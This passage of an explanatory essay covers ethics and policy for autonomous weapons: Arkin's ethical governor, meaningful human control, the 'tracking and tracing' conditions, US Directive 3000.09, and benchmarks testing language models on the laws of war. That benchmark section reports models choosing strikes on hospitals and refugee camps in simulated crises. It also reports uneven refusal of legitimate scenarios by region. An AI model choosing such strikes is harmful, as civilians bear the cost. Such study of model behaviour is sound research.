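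The tests showed that the rules worked as written when the simulation supplied the facts, including which vehicles belonged to the enemy and where the hospital stood. Arkin and colleagues state that accurate target recognition is a "major assumption" of the research. Their two examples give no error rate and include no enemy who tries to deceive the sensors. Arkin calls the whole effort "very preliminary" in the conclusions of his 2007 report, which Schneier (2008) quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

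### Machines without fear or anger

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin justifies building the laws of war into weapons with the hypothesis that robots can "behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He expects them to break the law less often than soldiers do, but not to be perfect.

A machine can hold its fire until someone shoots at it, whereas a soldier who sees a doubtful figure may fire because waiting could be fatal. A machine also won't act out of revenge for a friend's death. Arkin's evidence about soldiers included a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians and the angriest were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Mistreatment included hitting or kicking civilians and needlessly damaging property, so the survey is better evidence about the effects of anger than about unlawful killing.

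Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) point out in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that even drone pilots, who work far from the battlefield, suffer from fatigue, distress and overload, which slow their reactions and lead to mistakes.

The argument depends on what share of wrongful killings soldiers commit out of fear or anger, and on how well the machine tells civilians from fighters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly kill civilians in 10 of every 10,000 encounters, 6 times out of fear or anger and 4 times because they mistake a civilian for a fighter. A machine that feels neither fear nor anger would avoid the first 6. It could mistake civilians for fighters up to 9 times, more than twice as often as the soldiers, and still kill fewer civilians. If fear and anger account for only 1 of the 10, the machine has to recognise civilians almost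 as well as soldiers do.

Nobody has measured these numbers for a real weapon. Most of the errors on the Patriot batteries came from false labels and missing information, and staying calm would not have corrected them. The comparison also leaves out remotely controlled weapons. A pilot on another continent does not need to fire in self-defence either, so some of the benefit comes from taking the soldier out of danger and does not require letting the machine decide. A machine can put civilians' safety before its own only if its owner allows it. Arkin concedes that this is not guaranteed, and an army might prefer to protect an expensive drone.

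### Which rules software can apply

A no-strike zone is the easiest rule to encode. If d is the distance from the expected impact to the nearest protected building, r the radius of damage and e the combined error of the map and navigation, the rule is

d ≥ r + e

The prototype's bomb damages buildings within about 150 metres. Allowing for 30 metres of error, the weapon must aim it at least 180 metres from a hospital. The weapon can calculate this distance reliably if its map includes the hospital.

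Even this rule simplifies the law. Under the governor's text, civilian hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, but by law a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it and ignores a warning. Soldiers near a cemetery also remain lawful targets. The coded rules are stricter than the law in both cases, so an enemy could use them for protection. That may be acceptable, because when a drone refuses an attack, usually the only loss is the chance to hit the target. Adding the exceptions would require the software to determine whether the fire came from the hospital or the house behind it, and whether the warning gave people enough time.

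Distinction depends on λ and τ, but the law doesn't set τ. It requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, without specifying how much doubt. If τ is 0.95 and the software's estimates are accurate, 200 attacks at exactly that certainty would hit about ten targets that were not lawful. Raising τ to 0.999 would reduce that to an average of 0.2, but might leave the weapon with very few targets. If the software is overconfident, as a classifier can be in conditions unlike its training, neither calculation holds.

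The governor's algorithm holds fire on surrendered and wounded soldiers and alerts friendly forces to take them prisoner, but it has no method for recognising them. Recognising when civilians are taking part in fighting is harder still, because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and the two may look the same on camera.

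Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and one of Arkin's main critics, argues that better cameras won't close this gap, because no definition of a civilian is precise enough to program. The treaties mostly define civilians by what they are not, and leave soldiers to use common sense. Arkin replies that recognition will eventually be good enough, that soldiers make these mistakes too, and that the weapons should first be used on narrow missions with few civilians nearby. He has also supported a moratorium until machines can match soldiers. The two disagree less about present machines than about whether engineering can solve the remaining problem.

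Sharkey also separates an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is to choose the weapon and aiming point that do the least harm, and the governor's search handles a version of it. The hard problem is to decide whether the target is worth that harm. The governor takes the answer from the table, so people have already made the judgement when they rate the target and fill in the cells. At importance 5 the table allows even high civilian harm, although the law forbids excessive harm however valuable the target is.

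Arkin and colleagues never meant those cells for real use, but better values would not remove the difficulty. A convoy bringing ammunition to tonight's battle matters more than the same convoy driving home empty. Even the loaded convoy may become less important within minutes if a bridge ahead of it collapses. A rating made that morning could be badly out of date, and updating it requires understanding the whole battle.

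*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) suggests that the machine derive the weights itself. The machine would simulate scenarios with different levels of force protection and proportionality, then decide whether to fire. This goes further than the governor. The rover's operators chose the 0.5 that set how much driving a sample was worth, but here the weapon would determine how to weigh its own side's safety against harm to civilians.

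### Objections that do not depend on accuracy

Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, argues that a weapon should not decide to kill, even if it never misidentified anyone. He says the law requires a person to consider the particular case and find sufficient reason to take a life, much as a court must hear a case before it passes sentence. In his view, a killing decided by a program is arbitrary even if a person would have reached the same result, because the program has not considered the case.

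Arkin answers that civilians care most about surviving, and that there is a humanitarian duty to develop machines that would save more of them. No test could settle this disagreement, because somebody who accepts Asaro's premise would reject the weapon even if it halved civilian deaths, while Arkin would think the principle did not justify the extra deaths. Asaro's objection also applies to some older weapons. For example, nobody considers the particular soldier who drives over an anti-tank mine, so Asaro must either condemn such weapons or explain why they differ.

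The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from experience, its maker and its operator may both have too little control over it to be responsible for what it does. He called this a "responsibility gap". Arkin's responsibility advisor names a responsible person in advance, but signing doesn't give that person any more control over what a trained recognition system will do.

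### ASIMOV

DARPA returned to the question of measurement with a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts to develop ways of scoring how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it. The programme does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

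Arkin joined one of the teams, with Lockheed Martin. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues reuse the convoy, hospital and taxi as a test case and propose a scale. A score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets a military lawyer's minimum, and higher numbers give the percentage improvement on that minimum. Letters mark conduct beyond what the law requires, such as accepting an extra burden to spare civilians. They report no test results. The lawyer still has to decide what deserves a 1, which is the hardest step.

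A related project has produced results. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that DARPA funded and the ASIMOV contractor Kitware helped build, though the paper doesn't name the programme. The researchers broke five broad principles, such as reliability, into 135 measurable behaviours, then tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment in 215 settings.

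The quadcopter was good at telling military objects from civilian ones and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to bystanders, even in easy settings, and Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The failure is not very surprising, because the conditions they list for engaging a target include confidence and repeated sightings but not distance from civilians. Since the software recognised bystanders well, a simple rule like the governor's might have prevented many of these errors. The result supports Arkin on one point, that recognising civilians does not protect them unless some rule uses the information.

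The benchmark's score can rise when a machine fails a test, so a buyer who looked only at the score could mistake a worse run for a better one. In a worked example, a machine passes tests of difficulty 30, 80 and 50 in its first run and scores 30, the lowest of the three. In the second run it fails the easiest test, so its score rises to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 per cent. The final result is a score of 40 with 83 per cent confidence. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation cannot measure some things that matter in war, such as how well the hardware resists tampering.

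### What language models do with the law

Fixed rules are poorly suited to judgments that depend on context. Language models can process plain-language descriptions of a situation, so they might seem better suited to applying distinction and proportionality. Armed forces are exploring them mainly for planning and advice. Researchers have recently tested several different abilities, and a model can be good at one but poor at another.

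Most models can identify the correct rule when tested. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military law and ethics. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, scored 95.4 per cent, and the weakest scored 81.1. In one question, an attack is likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a significant military advantage, and the model must choose the constraint that applies. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive. The model doesn't have to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive, which a commander would have to decide.

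Models also tend to refuse openly unlawful requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado sent eight models 322 prompts that sought violations of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent, and the best, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent. An unlawful order in war may be harder to recognise, because it may name a building as the target without mentioning the civilians inside.

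*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models choose lawful actions without a reminder. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Each country could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, including strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. Of the three models tested, Gemini 2.5 chose civilian targets in about a sixth of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA 3.1 in two thirds. The expected civilian harm per strike also rose as the crises went on.

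GPT-4o's civilian strikes are consistent with its very good results in the other two experiments, because even a low rate of violations produces them regularly over enough decisions. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation. GPT-4o averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per simulation, or roughly 0.6 per cent of its choices. These are older models, and Drinkall warns that the casualty figures are only rough guides for comparison.

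In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, complying with IHL in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal rule applied. The three smallest models complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent and often approved strikes on hospitals without identifying them as protected. A model's refusal rate did not reliably indicate how lawful its answers were. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6 but complied less often when it answered. The three large commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar.

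Three of the nine language models tested also scored the results, using checklists that military lawyers had written, so differences of a few points between the leaders mean little. The gap between large and small models is too wide for this overlap to explain, and it matters most for a drone without a link. The largest models run in data centres, which a jammed drone cannot reach. The small ones could run on board, but on a gaming laptop they took about 27 to 31 seconds per decision, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover about 600 metres. Compressing the small models cut about ten seconds from each decision but made them comply with the law much less often, with Llama-3.2-3B falling from 31 per cent compliance to 7.5 per cent.

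A governor could correct some of these failures. In Drinkall's simulations the list of actions already identified the hospital and the refugee camp, so a short program could have blocked every strike on them, whichever model was choosing the actions. But the most common violation in WARBENCH was disproportionate force, at 38 per cent of the total, which a program cannot identify from a target's label.

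## Meaningful human control as a standard

Arkin proposed building the laws of war into the weapon. Many critics of autonomous weapons instead ask how much control people must keep over a machine that picks its own targets. Their usual answer is "meaningful human control". Governments broadly accept that humans should keep some role in the use of weapons, but they disagree about what makes that role meaningful.

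### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British minister promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But two years earlier, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting such a drone fire by itself would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

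Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) set the two statements side by side and introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule that requires states to review new weapons, objected that somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon, so setting parameters cannot be enough. The government still relied on setting parameters two months later, when a minister said that a person was always involved in setting them for defensive weapons with an automatic mode (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

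Article 36 wanted meaningful human control over "individual attacks". The people who plan and launch an attack would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. One attack could cover several objects, such as a column of tanks. Control would no longer be meaningful if the weapon made further attacks that each needed separate consideration.

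The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly after the first UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2014, often without the words "individual attacks". UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* warned that people might now mean control over a whole weapon system, its selection of targets or each attack. By 2016 campaigners were using the phrase to define the weapons they opposed. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control.

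### Three elements drawn from existing weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) approaches the question from current military practice. It describes a hypothetical person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person fires every shot but has no idea what the weapon is shooting at or why.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had proposed a much stricter standard in 2014. A commander would need full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown rock. They propose three elements instead:

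- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful;
- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that people can control it effectively.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can meet the standard of meaningful human control, even though all the pilot's information comes from sensors and a computer guides the missile. Crews of automatic defences against missiles and rockets, which at least 30 countries have, can also meet it because people decide when to activate these systems and can switch them off.

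Accepted weapons will tend to meet a standard based on them, which is a reason for some caution. But an accepted weapon can still fail it. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were in wide use, yet they failed the third element if Hawley is right about how poorly the Army had trained their crews. The Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the work, told the UN talks that the elements helped to explain how people control existing weapons, and took no position on whether states should adopt the concept (CNAS, 2015).

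### Tracking and tracing

These lists don't explain why a decision made hours before a shot should count as control over it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for an explanation in the philosophy of free will, adapting a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold people responsible for an action if it came from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them from going outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions from this.

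Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. It depends on how the system would behave if those facts were different, such as whether it would correctly detect the presence or absence of children at a target. A good record is not enough to show this. One image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A weapon could likewise get a perfect score on a test range by relying on an irrelevant feature.

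Tracing means that at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible for the crash because they earlier decided to drink and drive.

A weapon can meet both conditions even when it is used to commit a crime. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the law to carry out an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as controlled, because it does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly guilty. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a contrary view, that the system must respond to the reasons its user ought to have, not just the reasons the user actually has. On that view, the unlawful attack is not under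 meaningful control. The original version seems more useful for a treaty, since the law already forbids the attack and who is responsible for it is a separate question.

### A six-hour mission against radars

Suppose a commander sends a weapon to circle for six hours over a square of desert 30 kilometres on each side. It attacks only radars of one military type and cannot attack outside the square. Nobody can contact it after launch. Reconnaissance at the time of launch shows three such radars and no civilians. The commander has studied the weapon's tests and knows that it detects radar signals but not people.

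This case mostly meets the tracking condition. The weapon would ignore a weather radar, and it would still find a military radar that had moved within the square. It would not detect a herder beside the antenna, so the commander relies on herders staying away, which is reasonable in this desert. The case also meets the tracing condition, because the commander understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it.

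The duration already causes some difficulty. If a ceasefire begins in the third hour, the commander no longer has a reason to destroy the radars, but the weapon keeps attacking them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes this kind of failure, in which a system may follow the immediate reasons perfectly but miss the more distant ones. The commander's reasons would be much more likely to change during a flight of several days than during one of 20 minutes.

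Now put a village with a school in the square. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, warn that an enemy can quickly move a mobile radar next to a school or hospital. If a crew needs 10 minutes to pack up, drives 20 kilometres at 40 kilometres per hour and needs another 10 minutes to set up, the radar can be transmitting beside the school after

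10 + 30 + 10 = 50 minutes

For the remaining 310 minutes (86 per cent of the mission), the reconnaissance no longer shows that the school is safe. The commander would call off an attack beside the school, but the weapon would carry it out, so tracking fails.

The commander could restore tracking without watching each attack. Limiting the flight to 45 minutes would end it before the radar could start transmitting beside the school. A no-strike zone extending 2 kilometres around the village would also protect the school. Neither change would protect a bus that stops beside a radar in the open desert.

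The final case returns to the empty desert and changes only what people know. The commander has read in a brochure that the weapon recognises civilians. Its programmers know that it doesn't, but assume that commanders will check for civilians themselves. Tracing fails because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it. The programmers understand it, but only the commander accepts responsibility. The weapon may destroy all three radars and hurt no civilians, but only because the desert happened to be empty.

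| Mission | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours, empty desert, informed commander | Mostly holds | Holds |
| 45 minutes, village in the area, informed commander | Mostly holds | Holds |
| Six hours, village in the area, informed commander | Fails | Holds |
| Six hours, no attacks near the village, informed commander | Mostly holds | Holds |
| Six hours, empty desert, misinformed commander | Mostly holds | Fails |
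| Six hours, village in the area, misinformed commander | Fails | Fails |

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes testing weapons by time, geography and discernment. This makes the standard easier to apply, since a lawyer can write a time limit or a map boundary into an order. But the safe time limit depends on the place, since an hour may be too long over a village even if six hours is acceptable over one desert.

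### Approval of each shot, or control beforehand

The commander in the example never approves a particular shot. Asaro and some other critics insist that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. If the procedures work, commanders will send the weapon only where it will behave as they intend, and if they send it elsewhere, they are clearly to blame. The Dutch government has taken a similar position.

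Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander who is required to understand the weapon may not understand it. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before launch, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether the staff could switch it off immediately.

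Approval of each shot is also less common today than it sounds. Merel Ekelhof, whose research drew on conversations with more than 50 practitioners, describes an F-16 mission in *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that gives her own view. A pilot is to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives the coordinates, a description of the target, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and recommended weapons. The pilot flies to within range, and the computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bomb. The pilot presses the switch, probably without seeing the compound, and never does a legal analysis.

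Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander, rather than the pilot, had examined and approved the target. Ekelhof concludes that control is spread across the whole targeting process, and that whether the pilot has meaningful control may be the wrong question.

Her example is a strong argument against judging a weapon only by its operator, but it is weaker support for letting a weapon search for its own target. Several people had considered the compound in her example, and it couldn't move. In the desert, nobody has considered the particular radar in its surroundings at the time of the attack, and sharing the work among many people doesn't help if none of them makes that judgement.

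Some of the work can happen even earlier. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) explains that officials who review a new weapon can attach conditions, which then become part of training and the rules of engagement. For example, a reviewer could limit the radar weapon to 45 minutes wherever people live nearby. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", which people would draw up before deployment to establish who is responsible.

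If a person approves each shot, they can use the newest information, but they need a working link and enough time. If people set the controls before the attack, they need neither during it, but the controls cover only the situations they foresaw. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on how quickly the facts can change, so a rule that suits a missile defence may be reckless for a drone over a town.

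### A standard that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, reject a single rule for all weapons, but in every case they want humans to stop the weapon when it malfunctions, remain liable to punishment for crimes, and make the moral decision about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. They grade the level of control on a scale adapted from Sharkey.

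| Level | Division of work | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Everywhere, by default |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | Everywhere, by default |
| 3 | A program selects and a human must approve | Targets planned in advance; attacks on people where there are no civilians, such as the high seas |
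| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto | Defences against incoming shells and missiles |
| 5 | No human takes part after activation | Nowhere, unless limits on time and area are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the target |

States would have to agree on each exception to levels 1 and 2. The six-hour mission is at level 5, so it would fail the standard even in the empty desert. Radars have crews, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to check whether anyone under attack has surrendered or is wounded. They also want more human control over weapons that circle in search of a target, because circling makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

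One way to judge human control is by whether a person or the weapon chooses the targets, as the British Brimstone missile illustrates. If an operator picks out a line of tanks and fires several missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, the operator has chosen the targets. If the operator only draws a box on a map and the missile looks for targets inside it, the missile has chosen them. An early version of Brimstone worked only in the second way. The Royal Air Force found this incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and urgently asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

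This approach is stricter than tracking and tracing, which could permit the desert mission. It guards against a commander who is wrongly confident that the desert is empty, but it would let radar operators protect their radars by jamming the link. States would also find it hard to agree on exceptions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that major military powers will soon accept a binding rule.

### The responsibility gap and the replies to it

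Accountability was one of the main reasons for proposing human control. Matthias's "responsibility gap" becomes most serious when a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain how everyone involved might escape conviction. International criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge. The commander didn't choose the target and can say the weapon's mistake was unforeseeable. The programmers, manufacturers and reviewers can each say they played a small part and could not test every situation. A court may then find that the outward elements of a crime are present but that nobody had the required intent or knowledge.

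The philosopher Susanne Burri answers that a conscientious commander would use the weapon only where the conditions for a permissible attack are met. A commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for that decision. Johannes Himmelreich adds that control does not require certainty. In his account, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would follow from an order the commander can give and would not occur without that order. The commander in the desert has this kind of control over the destruction of the radars.

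Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must first know whether the real battlefield resembles the expected one. In a crowded town, against an enemy trying to surprise the attacker, perhaps nobody can judge that. Burri could respond that a commander who cannot judge it should not launch the weapon. That is convincing as a moral claim, but it doesn't fully close the legal gap, because taking a careless risk may not amount to intent or knowledge.

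Another reply is to make the state pay for all civilian harm, whoever was at fault. This would help victims and give armies a reason to be careful. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that compensation does not replace punishment, and quote the Nuremberg tribunal's statement that crimes "are committed by men, not by abstract entities".

The gap can arise with supervised weapons, not only with autonomous ones, as in the Patriot shootings that Horowitz and Scharre cite. Some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody deserves punishment, whatever the weapon. Appointing a culprit in advance would be a poor solution because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out, blaming people who lacked control is unfair and hard to enforce in court. They see tracing mainly as a way to prevent harm, since someone who understands the weapon and expects to answer for it has both the ability and a motive to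 intervene in time.

### Vagueness, nominal approval and human error

Ekelhof complains in a later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". Amoroso and Tamburrini see an advantage in this ambiguity, because governments that disagree about details can still discuss the same idea. But an engineer cannot design a weapon to meet a standard this vague.

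Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* argues that requiring commanders to gather information about the target and the weapon's effects adds nothing, because the law already requires it. Whether this matters depends on the standard's purpose. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish people who see the standard as a way to help weapons comply with existing law from those who want a separate rule. If the standard is meant to help with compliance, repeating the law can still be useful to designers. A separate rule would go further, because it could make a weapon illegal even if the weapon complied with all existing law. Article 36, for example, demands control over every individual attack, which it says existing law doesn't explicitly require.

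Human approval can also be nominal. Article 36 (2015) insists that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer says so, and automation bias makes this a realistic worry. Armed forces could measure the problem by mixing false targets into exercises. Suppose one in ten of the machine's proposals is wrong, and operators approve 98 per cent of the correct proposals and 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The share of approved targets that are wrong is then

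(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7 per cent

so their approval has hardly improved on the machine's 10 per cent. If they approved only 20 per cent of the wrong proposals, the share would fall to about 2.2 per cent. Both groups are formally in the loop, but only the second exercises much control.

Pointing to machines' errors does less to answer Arkin's objection that humans also err, because machines may improve. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that humans and machines make different kinds of mistakes. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would easily notice. A person could therefore prevent some disasters even if the machine made fewer mistakes overall. This is a good argument for combining human and machine judgment when the person has time and independent information. It is weaker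 when the person, like the Patriot crews, has little information beyond the machine's label.

### American, British and ICRC wordings

Governments and the ICRC have mostly used terms other than "meaningful human control", and the differences affect what a commander may do. The last column applies each wording to the six-hour mission over the empty desert without a communications link.

| | Wording or proposal | The six-hour mission |
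|---|---|---|
| United States, 2012 directive | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Could pass, if the judgement made before launch is appropriate |
| United Kingdom, defence AI strategy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Could pass, because the empty desert is part of the context |
| ICRC, 2021 position | A ban on weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design; limits on the rest, including supervision and a veto | Fails, because nobody can supervise or stop the weapon |

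British ministers promised "control" in 2013, but the wording has since loosened to "involvement", which could describe a much smaller role. In UNA-UK's statement *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners welcome the government's acceptance that some weapons would be unacceptable but complain that the policy lacks detail.

The word "appropriate" lets a government adjust the human role to the weapon, as Amoroso and Tamburrini recommend, but it leaves open who decides what is appropriate and by what test. The ICRC's proposal is easier to check, because an inspector can find out whether an operator can stop a weapon. It differs from Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme mainly in how it treats unforeseen weapons. Under the ICRC's proposal, a new weapon that falls outside the bans is lawful if it respects the limits, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to choose each target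 until states agree otherwise.

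## United States policy and the dispute over suppliers' limits

The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in 2023. It sorts weapons by who selects the target, sets requirements for design and testing, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons, but it doesn't ban any. In 2026 the directive became part of a wider argument about who may limit American weapons, after the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons.

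The 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can examine, but it may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the policy every year. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one internally. The memorandum also required a classified annex, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

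### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) separates weapons by what an operator does after switching them on.

| Category | The operator's part | Example | Approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a "specific target group" | A drone that steers itself to a truck an operator marked | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | A Patriot battery in automatic mode | Not needed for defence against objects such as missiles; needed for most other uses |
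| Autonomous, without supervision | Activates the weapon | The Harpy | Needed, unless the weapon uses only non-lethal means such as jamming |

A specific target group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a weapon that attacks any tank of that model selects its own targets.

Under the exemption in the middle row, the systems behind the 2003 Patriot shootings can skip the senior review. The exemption covers defence against "materiel" targets, which presumably include aircraft with people in them. These systems still go through ordinary testing and legal review, as Patriot did.

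A weapon's category depends partly on how its owner intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission while an operator watches. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. With that requirement, the drone is semi-autonomous, but its owner might be able to make it autonomous by changing only a procedure or a setting. The directive partly addresses this. Commanders may not use a weapon outside its approved category, and a weapon with an autonomous mode doesn't qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption.

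Mines fall outside the directive altogether, as do cyber weapons and unarmed machines.

### Judgment, time and area

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment varies with the situation. Most of the phrase's meaning comes from the requirements around it. Operators must be able to see which actions they perform and which the weapon performs. The weapon must show its status clearly and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment.

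The closest thing to a fixed limit is the requirement that a weapon complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version covered only time, and the 2023 version added the area and other conditions.

Neither version gives a number of minutes or kilometres. If a commander intends a Harpy to search for nine hours, the limit is nine hours, and the weapon complies by stopping then. The rule therefore keeps the weapon within its orders but does not restrict how broad those orders can be. It also does not define what ending an attack involves, which matters for an explosive drone that has too little battery to fly home.

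The directive requires realistic testing that includes an enemy who adapts. After a software change, the Pentagon must check that safety features still work, and someone must keep watching for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. The directive also requires tests of whether AI components are robust and whether engineers can reprogram them quickly. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* states that the directive does not cover specific testing protocols for AI, which is fair if "protocols" means detailed procedures.

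The directive sets no pass mark for weapon tests. It requires them to provide "sufficient confidence", whereas the rules for American rockets can set a numerical reliability target. The 2012 text said that testing would "ensure" the result, which no test can do. The newer wording is more accurate, but it also leaves more to the judgment of the officials who read the results.

### What changed about lost communications

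The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link could therefore finish attacking a truck its operator had selected, but could not choose and attack another.

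The 2023 text omits this rule. The omission changes little for a drone that is meant to hunt for targets by itself once its communications link fails. Because such a drone has an autonomous mode, it needs approval from senior officials under both versions, and both allow them to grant it.

The omission matters more for a drone that isn't meant to choose its own targets. Under the 2012 rule, the Pentagon could not accept a semi-autonomous weapon designed so that, after jamming interrupted its software, it would resume by locking on to the nearest vehicle. Under the 2023 text, designers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by jamming and degraded communications. This is explained there as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". In effect, the change replaced a fixed limit with a risk that officials weigh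 against the mission. Engineers may well build the same drone under both versions, since the definition of semi-autonomous still covers only targets that an operator selected, but an inspector could have checked compliance with the older rule more easily.

People disagreed about the revision as a whole. Michael Horowitz, who worked with Scharre on human control before heading the Pentagon office responsible, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change". Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the Pentagon that its core was unchanged. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service. The new exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles supports Klare's view, but the revision also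 adds the limit on area and more monitoring.

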